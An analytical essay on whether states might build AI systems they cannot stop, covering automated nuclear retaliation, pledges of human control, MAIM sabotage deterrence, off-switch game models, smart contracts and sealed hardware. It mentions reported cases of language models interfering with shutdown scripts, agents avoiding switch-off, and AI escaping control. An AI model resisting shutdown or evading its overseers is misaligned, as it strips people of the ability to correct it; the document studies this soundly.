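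Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, argued that the United States should consider automating its response to a nuclear attack. They wrote that Russian and Chinese modernisation was rapidly reducing the time available to detect a launch, decide on a response and order it. Air University's text of the article lists hypersonic weapons, stealthy nuclear-armed cruise missiles and weaponised AI, and argues that the existing command system might be too slow for the president to make a considered decision and transmit it once these are in use. They concluded that the country might need "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence" (quoted in Schwartz and Horowitz).

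Five years later, the same two writers argued in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, published in War on the Rocks, that events had strengthened their case. China had begun rapidly expanding its arsenal, Russia had invaded Ukraine and made repeated nuclear threats, and North Korea was building many more weapons. They now described their proposal as an "artificial intelligence-enabled" command system that would partly address the problem. That description could also fit a system that speeds up warnings and messages but leaves the launch decision to the president.

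Their argument is mainly about ensuring that the United States could still retaliate after an attack, although the Modern War Institute notes that some American supporters of a dead hand also want to make the country's threats more credible. *Strangelove redux* (Field, 2019), a news report for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, described the plan as giving AI control of the launch button and noted its similarities to the Soviet system. A fully automatic American system would go further than Perimeter, whose crew probably kept the final decision.

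Some critics of full automation see benefits in other uses of AI. Jessica Cox and Heather Williams, whom Schwartz and Horowitz quote, think it could help with early warning and with finding weaknesses in a country's own command system. But they insist that "we cannot outsource nuclear decision-making", because accountable people should make the moral judgements these decisions require.

Another reply is that the United States has less need of automation than most nuclear states. Horowitz and colleagues expect countries with secure forces to keep the systems they already have, because extra speed would not be worth the risk of an accident. Schwartz and Horowitz recommend strengthening the forces that would survive a first strike. This would make a country less tempted to automate and less exposed to automated threats from others. It would not by itself remove the threat of decapitation, which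 is the stronger part of Lowther and McGiffin's case, but airborne command posts and clear lines of succession can deal with much of that threat without removing anyone's power to refuse.

The argument from shrinking time also depends on when the machine would fire. If it fired on warning, to save the missiles in their silos, it would have to act on the kind of data that produced the false alarms of 1979 and 1980. A stealthy cruise missile might give no warning, and a faster computer cannot respond to a missile its sensors have missed. If the machine waited for nuclear explosions, it would need to survive the attack, but speed would matter much less. Submarines can wait for hours, so a surviving commander could make the decision instead.

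An automated system would also give enemies a new target. Someone who broke into it might try to start a war or prevent retaliation. Schwartz and Horowitz cite war games that Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues ran with military officers, officials and academics from several countries. Many players who had a way to hack their opponent's nuclear command system used it in a crisis. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 per cent of the groups with such access launched a nuclear attack. These were only games, but the result suggests that a weakness in a command system can encourage escalation before anyone has exploited it successfully.

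### Pledges to keep people in control

Several nuclear states have publicly promised not to hand the launch decision to a machine. In a working paper for the 2022 review of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States, Britain and France promised to keep human control and involvement in all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The paper did not mention AI. In its Nuclear Posture Review of the same year, the United States also promised to keep a "human in the loop" for actions critical to the president's decisions to begin or end nuclear use.

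The United States then left similar language out of a broader agreement, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. According to Shanahan, the original draft called for human control over nuclear decisions, but the final text does not mention nuclear weapons. Horowitz says sixty countries have endorsed the declaration.

China joined the other three states on the central point in November 2024, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The statement is not legally binding, and Shanahan noted in September 2025 that it was not yet clear how later administrations would follow it up. He saw no evidence at that time that any nuclear state intended to build AI directly into its nuclear command systems or formal decision procedures.

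These promises allow more automation than they may seem to. General Anthony Cotton, the head of US Strategic Command, told senators in March 2025 that his command would use AI to "enable and accelerate" decision-making but keep the AI subordinate to human authority. Herbert Lin, a Stanford researcher whom the Modern War Institute cites, complains that phrases such as "human in the loop" are too vague. It is often unclear whether they cover the assessment of early-warning data or only the final order. A president who approved a launch within minutes because a program recommended it would still be in the loop, as would the crew in Perimeter's bunker.

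Russia has made no comparable pledge, according to Schwartz and Horowitz. The Modern War Institute calls Russia's position ambiguous and notes that the country has reportedly kept Perimeter. Russia is also developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone that would carry a nuclear warhead. A machine would deliver the weapon, but that does not by itself show that a machine would decide when to use it. North Korea moved in the opposite direction from the four states that made pledges when it adopted its 2022 law on automatic strikes.

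In August 2026 Schwartz and Horowitz still described the understanding between Washington and Beijing as informal. They called for a legally binding ban on automated nuclear launch that would include more nuclear states and require each to write the ban into its own law. They also suggested that governments announce in advance that they would impose sanctions on any state caught building such a system.

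They admit that compliance with a ban would be extremely hard and perhaps impossible to verify. An inspector who cannot confirm that a state has removed its override would also struggle to confirm that people still make the decision. A ban could still discourage automated threats, because a leader who had signed it could not announce such a system without admitting a breach. Putin, the leader in the survey, has made no such commitment.

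## Why a state might want an AI system that it cannot stop

A ban on automated nuclear launch would cover only a small part of what governments might use AI for. A state may also run AI systems that defend its networks, direct its drones or design its weapons. It would normally keep the ability to issue a stop order, a command from a system's owner to shut it down. But it might weaken that ability on purpose, to resist coercion, keep a system working through an attack, or make retaliation certain.

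### Resisting coercion

Suppose a government uses AI to direct the drones that patrol a disputed strait, and a stronger neighbour threatens to bomb its ports unless it grounds the drones. If the government can ground them, it must give in or lose its ports. If it can't, the demand is pointless, and the neighbour must accept the patrols or fight them. Norway protected its mobilisation in much the same way in 1949, by ordering that any instruction to stop be treated as false.

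Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) write in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, that AI agents could carry out commitments with complicated conditions, but that other states may believe those commitments only to the extent that no human can intervene. This gives an agent's owner a reason to remove human control. Hammond and colleagues also expect that such commitments could make coercion with AI-controlled weapons more frequent, so a state that used them to resist a threat could later use them to threaten others.

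The drones protect the government from pressure only if the neighbour learns, before it commits itself to an attack, that nobody can ground them. Proving this would be as hard as proving that a missile has no override. The neighbour could also switch to demanding that engineers cut the power to the control centre, or that the government stop supplying fuel. To be safe from coercion, the government would have to be unable to interfere with the system in any way, which is a much stricter condition than having no off switch.

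A neighbour that believes all this may still attack. Suppose a war over the drones would do the neighbour 50 units of harm. If the patrols do it 30 units of harm, it will tolerate them, and the government will have gained by giving up the option of backing down. If the patrols do it 70 units of harm, it will fight a war that the government could have avoided by backing down at the last moment. The government has to remove the off switch before it knows how much the patrols harm the neighbour.

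An off switch is also useful in bargaining, because a state that can halt a system can offer to do so in exchange for something. A state can resist coercion without losing this advantage. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, proposes that the United States commit itself to specific responses, such as sanctions, if another state attacks American AI infrastructure or steals a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI). Officials would keep the detailed plan largely classified and publish a shorter, less specific version. This would give other states more to lose from coercion while leaving the government free to stop its own systems.

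### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

A rival that can't pressure a state into halting an AI system may try to disable the system. Cold War planners kept lists of airfields and missile silos to attack, and *AI Sovereignty* (2026) calls it plausible that states will similarly target the data centres that train and run military AI. An attacker could also disrupt supply chains, or use propaganda to inflame local opposition to the power and water projects that the centres need.

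Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang based a theory of deterrence on this vulnerability in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the "mutual assured destruction" of the nuclear age. The theory concerns superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks.

The argument begins with a state that lets AI systems do AI research by themselves, each generation designing the next. That state might soon have weapons no rival could resist, or it might lose control of the AI. Either outcome would endanger its rivals. Since they could not trust its assurances, they would sabotage the project before it succeeded. They might start with covert interference in training, then move to open cyberattacks, and finally strike data centres. A state that expected this would have less reason to race ahead.

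In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja stress that MAIM relies on pre-emption, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons. A saboteur therefore doesn't need forces that can survive a first strike, but it does need a target it can damage.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney estimates how likely this is, taking the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect a lone American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If China did expect this, he gives a 60 per cent chance that it would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage. If that happened, he gives a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. The probability of all three is therefore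 about 25 per cent.

### Does MAIM reward hardening?

MAIM can work only while AI projects remain easy to damage, so a state that wants to continue its own project has a reason to protect it. In a hypothetical case, a project is worth 100 to its owner and rivals have an 80 per cent chance of wrecking it, so its expected value is 20. If the owner spends 20 on protection and cuts that chance to 30 per cent, the expected value rises to 70, a net gain of 30.

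Hendrycks and Khoja reply that hardening is expensive and slow. Large data centres take up too much space and give off too much heat to go underground easily, and protecting them uses money that could fund research. They also argue that a state that hardened its project despite warnings would reveal hostile intentions and give its rivals grounds for stronger measures. In the example, hardening would no longer be worthwhile if it added ten percentage points to the chance of a war counted as a loss of 300. MAIM's supporters therefore want states to avoid hardening that rivals could see as a drastic escalation.

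In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), stability depends on each side being able to see and sabotage the other's AI projects. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, rivals could threaten them only with missiles, which would be dangerously unstable.

Several critics draw the opposite conclusion and recommend hardening AI infrastructure. In the RAND essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr recommends that the United States hide, disperse and harden its AI infrastructure. He argues that nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to disarm the other by striking first, so a system built on the ability to strike first reverses that logic. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), also writing for RAND, favour more resilient AI infrastructure in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic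 Risk and Promoting Stability*.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney suggest that the United States could harden its AI projects, conceal their progress and promise massive retaliation for any attack on them. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM would be if states had no firm agreement on what would provoke an attack.

Others doubt that sabotage would achieve enough to deter anyone. According to *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), developers could resume training from the last undamaged copy of a model. The essay cites Stuxnet, a computer worm that destroyed Iranian nuclear centrifuges but probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have. In two tabletop exercises, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's AI projects covertly, which slowed both sides but stopped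 neither. If this small sample is representative, MAIM would be a weak deterrent, but states would also have less need to harden their AI projects against sabotage.

On balance, MAIM rewards hardening unless rivals notice the work early and punish it before it is finished. It is doubtful that they would notice. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that MAIM's supporters underestimate how hard it is to observe a rival's progress.

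### When protection also blocks the owner

A state can protect an AI system from outsiders and still be able to stop it, since even a heavily guarded data centre can have an off switch. But if designers expect an attack on the leaders, or on the links between the leaders and the system, they may build it to keep working when it loses contact with headquarters, to run from many places at once, and to treat stop orders as possible forgeries by a saboteur. Each of these features would also make it harder for a government that had changed its mind to shut the system down.

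Suppose a system runs at ten sites, any one of which can keep it going. A saboteur with a 50 per cent chance of destroying each site has about a one in a thousand chance of destroying them all. But if the owner's stop order has a 95 per cent chance of reaching each site, the chance that it reaches all ten is about 60 per cent. The owner can try again, as long as the failed links recover and the remaining sites do no serious harm in the meantime.

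Removing the off switch to protect a system from sabotage would also remove a defence against saboteurs who corrupt the system instead of destroying it. Delaney suggests that China might hide malicious code in American training runs, or merely claim to have done so, to make the United States distrust its own models. The United States would then want to halt the affected systems and inspect them. MIRI points out that turning off the power could stop a destructive worm before it had spread through all the hardware.

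### Advanced AI and the fear of losing a second strike

A rival's AI could also make a state fear for its nuclear forces. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) consider artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. They argue that the main question is whether AGI could disable a rival's nuclear arsenal. If it couldn't, the first country to build it would still face nuclear retaliation and could not rule the world. If AGI could disable the arsenal, that country might soon be the only one with usable nuclear weapons.

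Goldstein and Salib are unsure which is more likely. Nuclear weapons use old and fairly simple technology, have no network connection to hack, and are hard to locate. Seawater also limits how far away a submarine can be heard. The systems that carry launch orders may be more vulnerable. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) is more pessimistic. It suggests that by the mid-2030s AI-assisted research could make military hardware ten times cheaper to develop and manufacture, so that a country with a lead in AI could build enough to attempt a disarming first strike.

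Governments might respond to this prospect by loosening their own control over nuclear weapons. If American officials feared that AI-guided drones could kill the president, they could give more people the authority to launch. A government could also build a dead hand, a system that launches automatically unless someone sends a coded cancellation at regular intervals. A weaker state might threaten to detonate a hidden stockpile on its own territory, counting on the damage to the world's climate to deter an attack. Missile defences would be useless against that threat, which is close to Kahn's doomsday machine.

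Goldstein and Salib call these measures extraordinarily dangerous because they would make an accidental or rogue launch much more likely. They think a nuclear state might adopt them anyway if it considered the threat of domination serious enough. Soviet leaders rejected an automatic trigger, but they expected their mobile missiles and submarines to survive an attack, and a state that had lost confidence in such forces would be in a worse position.

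The dead hand that fires unless someone cancels it would be more prone to accidents than Perimeter, which also needed signs of a nuclear explosion. In the new design, silence alone would be enough. Suppose leaders have to send a cancellation every day, and on average it fails to arrive once in 10,000 days. Over 40 years, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − 0.9999¹⁴⁶¹⁰ ≈ 77 per cent.

Designers could allow for several missed messages or add sensors, but these precautions would make retaliation slower or less certain.

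This argument bears only indirectly on whether states would build AI systems that they can't stop, because a state under pressure from a rival's AI could respond with a device as simple as a timer.

### Automated retaliation without nuclear weapons

Nuclear threats also have limits that AGI would not remove. Goldstein and Salib note that the United States could not credibly threaten Russia with nuclear war over Ukraine, and probably could not do so with China over expansion in the South China Sea. In disputes like these, a state has more reason to look for other threats it could automate.

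A state might announce that if anyone shuts down its power grid with a cyberattack, an AI system will immediately shut down the attacker's grid without a further human decision. If the response depended on people, an attacker might expect the state's leaders to hesitate, or hope to cut the networks they would need to respond. A mistaken cyberattack would do far less harm than a mistaken nuclear launch, so a government might accept automation here while rejecting it for missiles.

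For the threat to work, the AI system must be able to identify the attacker, and its weapons must still be effective when it uses them. Cyber weapons often exploit software flaws that the target has not yet found. A state can't easily prove it has such a weapon, because a demonstration would help the target repair the flaw.

Identifying the attacker is the weakest part of the plan. Wildeford and Delaney warn that AI could imitate another country's coding style and communications, or that an attack might come from a swarm of AI agents with no clear operator. If a country suffered 20 serious cyberattacks a year and its system identified the right culprit 95 per cent of the time, it would retaliate against an innocent country about once a year. A third country could also start a fight between two rivals by making an attack on one look like the work of the other.

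The conflict might also spread beyond computer networks. Wildeford and Delaney point out that in its 2018 nuclear posture review, the United States said it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja cite similar remarks by American generals and note that no cyberattack has taken down the American power grid, even though the government has never said exactly what would provoke a response. This is weak evidence that the threat worked, because nobody knows how many adversaries wanted to attack the grid, but it suggests that a state may be able to deter such attacks without automating its response.

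Automated systems on both sides could also escalate a conflict faster than people could intervene. Hammond and colleagues describe the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the American stock market lost about a trillion dollars in 15 minutes. Later research found that trading algorithms contributed to the crash but did not cause it. Trading stopped temporarily, and Hammond and colleagues suggest that regulators could require similar pauses for other automated systems. Two states could not use such a pause if nobody could halt their retaliation systems.

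### The dead-hand case study

Hammond and colleagues illustrate the danger with a case study, "Dead Hands and Automated Deterrence". They say Perimeter automatically guaranteed a launch if the Soviet leaders were out of action, which made the threat of retaliation credible but left little chance of stopping the system once it was triggered. Most of the evidence contradicts this account. A crew probably made the final decision, and the Soviet government kept the system secret.

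The paper's other example is the Patriot battery that shot down a British aircraft in 2003. Its operators had one minute to override it, so this was a case of misplaced trust in a machine rather than deliberate commitment.

### Limiting AI to reassure a rival

A state might also give up some control over its AI to make others feel safer. Patell and Guest (2026) ask in *Demonstrating Restraint* how the United States could persuade its rivals that it would not use vastly superior AI to threaten their survival. If the United States couldn't persuade them, a rival might start a war to prevent it from getting that AI. A public promise would be weak because a country with such an advantage would have little to fear from breaking it.

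Patell and Guest therefore discuss "foreclosure guarantees", which would make it very difficult or impossible for the United States to use AI in this way. For instance, American AI systems could refuse to help design decisive weapons even when their own operators asked. The government could still switch such a system off and build a replacement without the restriction. To prevent this, each version would have to refuse to help build a successor that lacked the guarantee.

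Patell and Guest warn that this would probably require deliberately suppressing people's ability to change an AI system's goals, an ability that many researchers consider essential for preventing accidents. The same technique could lock in badly chosen or malicious principles. Current technology also cannot do this, because developers cannot yet make AI systems refuse reliably, and anyone with a model's weights can cheaply undo its training to refuse. A rival would also have to be sure that the United States had no other, secret system.

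Less ambitious measures might be enough. Patell and Guest argue that rivals may doubt that AI can deliver such dominance, or that the United States wants to use it against them. If so, a little reassurance could prevent a war without the government giving up control of its AI.

### How AI systems differ from nuclear forces

The comparison with nuclear forces is weakest in how states use the two technologies. Perimeter lay half dormant until a crisis, while many AI systems work every day. Wildeford and Delaney add that nuclear weapons are inert and very unlikely to launch on their own, whereas advanced AI systems may act independently and escape human control. The table shows how these and other differences affect the case for an AI system that its owner cannot stop.

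| | Nuclear retaliation | AI systems | Effect on the case for an unstoppable system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in use | Mostly idle until a crisis | Often in daily use | Raises the cost |
| Behaviour | Weapons do nothing until a launch | Owners may not foresee what the system will do | Raises the cost |
| Need for correction | Limited | Frequent | Weakens the incentive and raises the cost |
| Effect of an attack | May destroy most of the force for good | Often only a delay, if copies survive | Weakens the incentive |
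| Evidence of an attack | Nuclear explosions are hard to mistake | Sabotage may be hard to detect or trace | Weakens the incentive to automate retaliation |
| Speed | Minutes to decide | Sometimes too fast for people to respond | Strengthens the incentive |

The risk depends heavily on how long a system is in use. Suppose a system has a one in 10,000 chance each day of a fault that its owner can contain only by halting the system. Over a decade, the chance of at least one such fault is about 0.1 per cent for a retaliation system that leaders switch on for ten days, and about 31 per cent for an AI system that runs throughout.

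The need to correct an AI system also undermines the commitment, because a government that can update the system can send it an update that makes it stop. To make its threat believable, the government would have to give up updates as well as the off switch. It would then rely on a system whose faults it could not fix, while its rivals improved theirs. A retaliation system with simple, fixed rules would lose much less by going without updates.

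An AI system that cannot be stopped is most dangerous if it escapes human control altogether. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) argues that deterrence assumes an adversary that recognises threats and changes its behaviour to avoid punishment. A powerful AI system outside human control might not respond this way, especially if it could copy itself and secure its own computing power and energy. Rivals can avoid triggering a retaliation system by not attacking, but their restraint would not stop an AI system that was pursuing some other goal.

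The best argument for an AI system that a state cannot stop is the speed of AI systems, but speed only justifies letting a system start without permission. If a cyberattack can succeed before anyone has read the first alert, a government has good reason to automate its defences. It can still keep the power to stop them afterwards.

### What governments have done

There is no public evidence that any government has knowingly given up the ability to stop an AI system. The closest cases are Perimeter and North Korea's 2022 law, but Perimeter relied on fixed rules rather than AI, and the available accounts of the law do not show that a machine would carry out the strike.

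How much this proves depends on the motive. A state that wanted to resist coercion or deter attacks would have to tell its rivals what it had done, so outsiders would probably have heard about it. But if a state only wanted its system to survive sabotage, it would have reason to keep it secret, and outsiders might not learn of it for years.

The pressure may also have been too weak so far. Early in 2026, Mazarr saw no sign that either the United States or China expected a sudden strategic defeat from the other's progress in AI. He warned that this could change if one side came to believe a single breakthrough would decide the competition.

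AI developers still pause training. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. These pauses took place in peacetime, whereas a government that halted a military system during a crisis would have to worry about what its adversary might do in the meantime.

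## What decides whether an AI system can still be stopped

When a company pauses training, its own engineers stop a program in its own data centre. For a government to halt a military AI system during a crisis, five steps have to work: someone with authority has to give the stop order, the order has to reach the system, the system has to verify that it is genuine, the system has to carry it out, and every copy has to halt. If each step works 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all five work only about 77 per cent of the time.

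The owner can make any step easier to complete, but that often makes it easier for an enemy to switch the system off as well.

### From the order to the last copy

If only the head of government can order an AI system stopped, a single death can leave nobody able to do so. Letting any of fifty officials give the order reduces that risk, but an enemy could then stop the system by bribing, threatening or impersonating just one of them. The company that built the system may also be able to stop it. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs national security agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company or adversary can disable, degrade or materially change an AI system that agency staff depend on without the government's knowledge and approval.

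That question was part of a dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic, which objected to the use of its Claude models for mass surveillance or autonomous armed drones. The government labelled the company a supply chain risk, and a federal appeals court in Washington upheld one such label by two votes to one on 25 September (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority thought the Pentagon had "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude's design to keep it from doing authorised work. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the model after deployment, but the court thought it was enough that the company had trained the model and could in theory send updates. A court in California had ruled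 against a parallel label in August, and Anthropic has challenged the Washington decision.

If a company is no longer allowed to stop an AI system, the government can still order it stopped. But if the company discovers a dangerous fault, it has to persuade the government to act.

The system then has to check that the order is genuine, probably with a digital signature. The sender signs with a secret key, and the receiver checks the signature with a matching public key that cannot produce signatures. Guessing the secret key is practically impossible, so an enemy has to steal it or force someone to use it. An order from a captured minister would carry a valid signature. Norway's 1949 directive avoided that danger, but it also meant rejecting real orders to stop.

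How suspicious the system should be depends on the two possible mistakes. Suppose the owner loses D if the system ignores a genuine order and F if it obeys a false one. Obeying is better when the probability that the order is genuine is above

F/(F + D).

For a network defence system in peacetime, F might be 10 and D 90, so the system should obey any stop order with more than a 10 per cent chance of being genuine. During a war, F, the harm from a false stop, might be 900, which raises the threshold to 91 per cent. That justifies a stricter check, but in wartime a genuine order is also more likely to come late, over a damaged link, from a successor whose key the system does not recognise.

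Adding channels makes a stop order more likely to arrive, but it also gives an enemy more ways to break into the system. The owner also needs a reply to know that the system has halted, and a drone or submarine that sends one may reveal its position.

An AI system is easiest to stop when stopping it does not require its cooperation. Engineers can put the stop in a power switch or a separate, much simpler program. If the AI itself has to carry out the order, whether it stops depends partly on its training. Palisade Research, an American non-profit, reported in 2025 that some language models had interfered with a shutdown script to finish a task, in a few runs even after being told to allow the shutdown. Cutting the power avoids this problem but is not always safe, because a drone would fall and a network could lose its defences against attack. Designers therefore have to decide what each system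 should do when stopped, such as land, return to base or take no new action.

Finally, the order has to reach every copy, which is hard even if the owner knows where they all are, as in the earlier example of ten sites. A complete list of copies would help the owner, but anyone who stole it could use it to find targets. Halting the software also does not undo what it has already done. If it has launched an ICBM, for example, the missile has no destruct command.

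### The Off-Switch Game

A person's power to stop a machine is useful only if that person sometimes makes a better decision than the machine would. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this formally. A robot can act at once and bypass the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person can let it proceed or switch it off. The robot aims to do what is best for the person but is unsure what that is.

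Suppose an AI system that defends a government network is about to block a group of addresses. There is an 80 per cent chance that they belong to an attacker, in which case blocking them is worth 10, and a 20 per cent chance that they belong to a hospital, in which case it is worth −30. An officer can ring the hospital and find out.

| Choice | Attacker (80%) | Hospital (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
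| Block at once | 10 | −30 | 2 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for the officer | 10 | 0 | 8 |

Waiting is worth 6 more than the next best choice, and the whole gain comes from what the officer can find out. If the officer tossed a coin, the average would fall to 1, which is worse than blocking at once. If the officer approved everything that appeared on the screen, an extreme case of automation bias, it would fall to 2. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the officer always decides correctly, waiting is never the worse choice, and is strictly better whenever the robot assigns some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad.

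Real officers make mistakes. If this one makes the right decision with probability q, in either case, waiting is worth

8q − 6(1 − q) = 14q − 6.

Waiting is worth more than 2 as long as q is above about 57 per cent, so even a mediocre officer is worth waiting for. But if the system puts the chance of a hospital at only 1 per cent, it estimates that blocking at once is worth 9.6, and waiting is better only if the officer is right more than 97 per cent of the time.

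Such confidence is dangerous if it is misplaced. If the true chance of a hospital is still 20 per cent and the officer is right 90 per cent of the time, waiting is worth 6.6 and blocking at once is worth 2, but a system that estimated the chance at 1 per cent would block at once. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn designers that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct. They also found that an agent made more uncertain than the evidence justifies is less useful, and that this loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

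The veto is also worth less when waiting for the officer does harm. If that harm exceeds 6 in the example, because the attacker is copying files while the officer is on the telephone, the system should block first. The officer can still reverse the block afterwards.

An enemy who gains control of the switch also reduces its value. If an enemy controls the switch with probability f and always presses it, waiting is worth 8(1 − f). The cautious system should still wait unless f is above 75 per cent. The system that puts the chance of a hospital at 1 per cent should wait only if f is below about 3 per cent. A confident system therefore has reason to ignore the switch on even a small suspicion of interference.

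Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' model assumed a bell-shaped distribution of beliefs and a particular pattern of human error. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) later allowed any distribution of beliefs and any pattern of error, and found that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) reaches a more troubling result: when a machine has information that a person lacks, it sometimes avoids being switched off, even if its only goal is to help and the person is perfectly rational. The network system, for instance, might have a record that an alarming burst of traffic is a scheduled test. An officer who saw only the burst would sensibly order a stop, but carrying on would be better by the officer's own standards. Better communication never lowers the best result the two can achieve together. But limited communication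 can make the machine defer less often than it would with no communication at all, so letting an AI system explain itself to its operators does not necessarily make it easier to stop.

In the model, the person is also the machine's only source of information about what is best. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a machine with other sources might disable the switch and learn more before deciding.

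For states, the game's largest omission is a rival. The person and the machine have the same goal, and nobody else is watching whether the switch works. In Schelling's theory, a state might gain by removing a switch because an opponent would then back down. The veto in the example is worth 6, so a state would need to expect extra deterrence worth more than 6 to justify giving it up.

### Contracts that nobody can change

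Some software is already beyond its maker's control. A blockchain is a shared record that thousands of computers keep synchronized, and a smart contract is a program stored in that record. Anyone can run it by sending it a transaction. Many developers keep a key that lets them change or pause their contracts, but they can also publish a contract without one or give up the key later.

The makers of Tornado Cash, a service on the Ethereum blockchain, gave up control of its contracts, the programs that run it, in 2020. The service pools users' deposits so that outsiders cannot easily link a withdrawal to the depositor. In August 2022 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on it, alleging that people had used it to launder more than $7 billion, some of it stolen by North Korean hackers. The sanctions made it illegal for Americans to use the contracts, but the contracts kept running.

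Six users sued, and in November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* that the unchangeable contracts were not property the Treasury could block under the relevant law, because nobody could own them or keep others from using them. The court left it to Congress to fill any gap in the law. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

Prosecutors had more success against the developers. A Dutch court convicted one, Alexey Pertsev, of money laundering in May 2024. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted another, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on the more serious charges. Neither man could have switched off the pools, even under a court order.

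This is good evidence that a program can keep running after its makers lose control of it, even when a powerful government wants it stopped. It also partly solves the problem of proof, because anyone can read a contract on the blockchain and check that it contains no command for changing it, which they couldn't do with software in a foreign bunker.

Smart contracts on Ethereum are hard to remove because thousands of strangers keep the same record on their own computers, but those people can agree to change it. In 2016 an attacker exploited a flaw in the contract of an investment fund called The DAO and drained about 3.6 million ether, Ethereum's currency. Most of the network's participants agreed to alter the shared record and return the money. A military system would normally run on one government's computers, which that government could change or unplug without asking anybody.

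A contract of this kind also follows short, fixed rules and has no sensors. A state could lock up money in one and forfeit it if the state broke a promise, but someone would have to enter into the contract whether the promise had been broken. Whoever controlled that entry would decide whether the state lost the money. A large AI model is also far too big to run on a blockchain such as Ethereum.

### Agents sealed in protected hardware

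A large model can run on a processor with a "trusted execution environment", a sealed area that the computer's owner cannot read or alter by ordinary means. The chip can sign a statement identifying the program inside, which an outsider can compare with published code.

In October 2024 the AI developer Nous Research and the blockchain research company Flashbots used this method to give a language-model agent control of its own social media account. Software inside the sealed area changed the account's passwords, so that neither team knew them and both were locked out. The developers had programmed the software to hand the passwords back after a set period.

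A signed statement of this kind would help a state prove which program it was running, which it could not do by publishing source code alone. A rival would still have to trust the company that made the chip and take the state's word that the chip was connected to real weapons, with no switch between them.

The owner of the building can also still cut the power. Protected hardware is meant to keep the owner from reading a program's secrets or changing the program undetected, but it cannot keep the program running. In 2025 several groups of researchers showed that people with physical access to a server could extract secrets from this kind of hardware, and a state always has physical access to its own machines. The Nous Research agent also depended on a social media company that could have suspended its account at any time.

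To make an AI system unstoppable, a state would have to give up control of the electricity, the buildings and the network as well as the code. It could do this by spreading copies across computers it did not own, but then it could not protect the copies, repair them or keep an enemy from studying them.

### Designs that keep a stop

Designers can make a system hard for an enemy to interfere with and still leave the owner a way to stop it. Four such designs differ in how much credibility and ability to survive an attack they give up.

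| Design | Cost in credibility | Cost in survival |
|---|---|---|
| Several key-holders | A rival may expect enough of them to agree to a stop | An attack may leave too few of them to control the system |
| Activation only in a crisis | A rival may doubt that leaders will switch it on | A surprise attack may come first |
| Authority that lapses unless renewed | Leaders can give in by doing nothing | An enemy who cuts contact for long enough outlasts it |
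| Halting when contact is lost | A rival can expect to stop the system itself | Jamming stops it at once |

When several people hold keys, the most important choice is how many must agree. Suppose five officials each hold a key, the government can reach each of them 90 per cent of the time, and each key has a 5 per cent chance of being in enemy hands. If any three can order a stop, the government can give the order about 99 per cent of the time, and the enemy has about a 0.1 per cent chance of holding enough keys to forge it. With a single official, those figures would be 90 and 5 per cent. If any one of the five officials could order a stop, the enemy's chance would rise to 23 per cent.

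This advantage disappears after a successful attack on the leadership. If each official then has only a 40 per cent chance of being alive and in contact, the chance that at least three are available is 32 per cent, which is worse than the 40 per cent chance of reaching a single official. The figures assume that the officials' fates are independent, which is false if they are in the same building.

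Perimeter relied on being activated only in a crisis. That approach does not suit a system that defends networks every day. It may also suit a complex AI system less well than a system that follows simple rules, because operators would have little experience of how a rarely used AI behaves once switched on.

If an AI system's authority lapses unless leaders renew it, the system stops when renewals no longer arrive. This is the opposite of a dead hand, which fires unless leaders cancel it. Suppose each renewal lasts three days and leaders send one every day. If one message in a hundred fails, independently, the chance of three failures in a row is one in a million, so the system would rarely stop by accident. But if the owner's ordinary stop order could not get through, a faulty system might run for up to three days before it halted.

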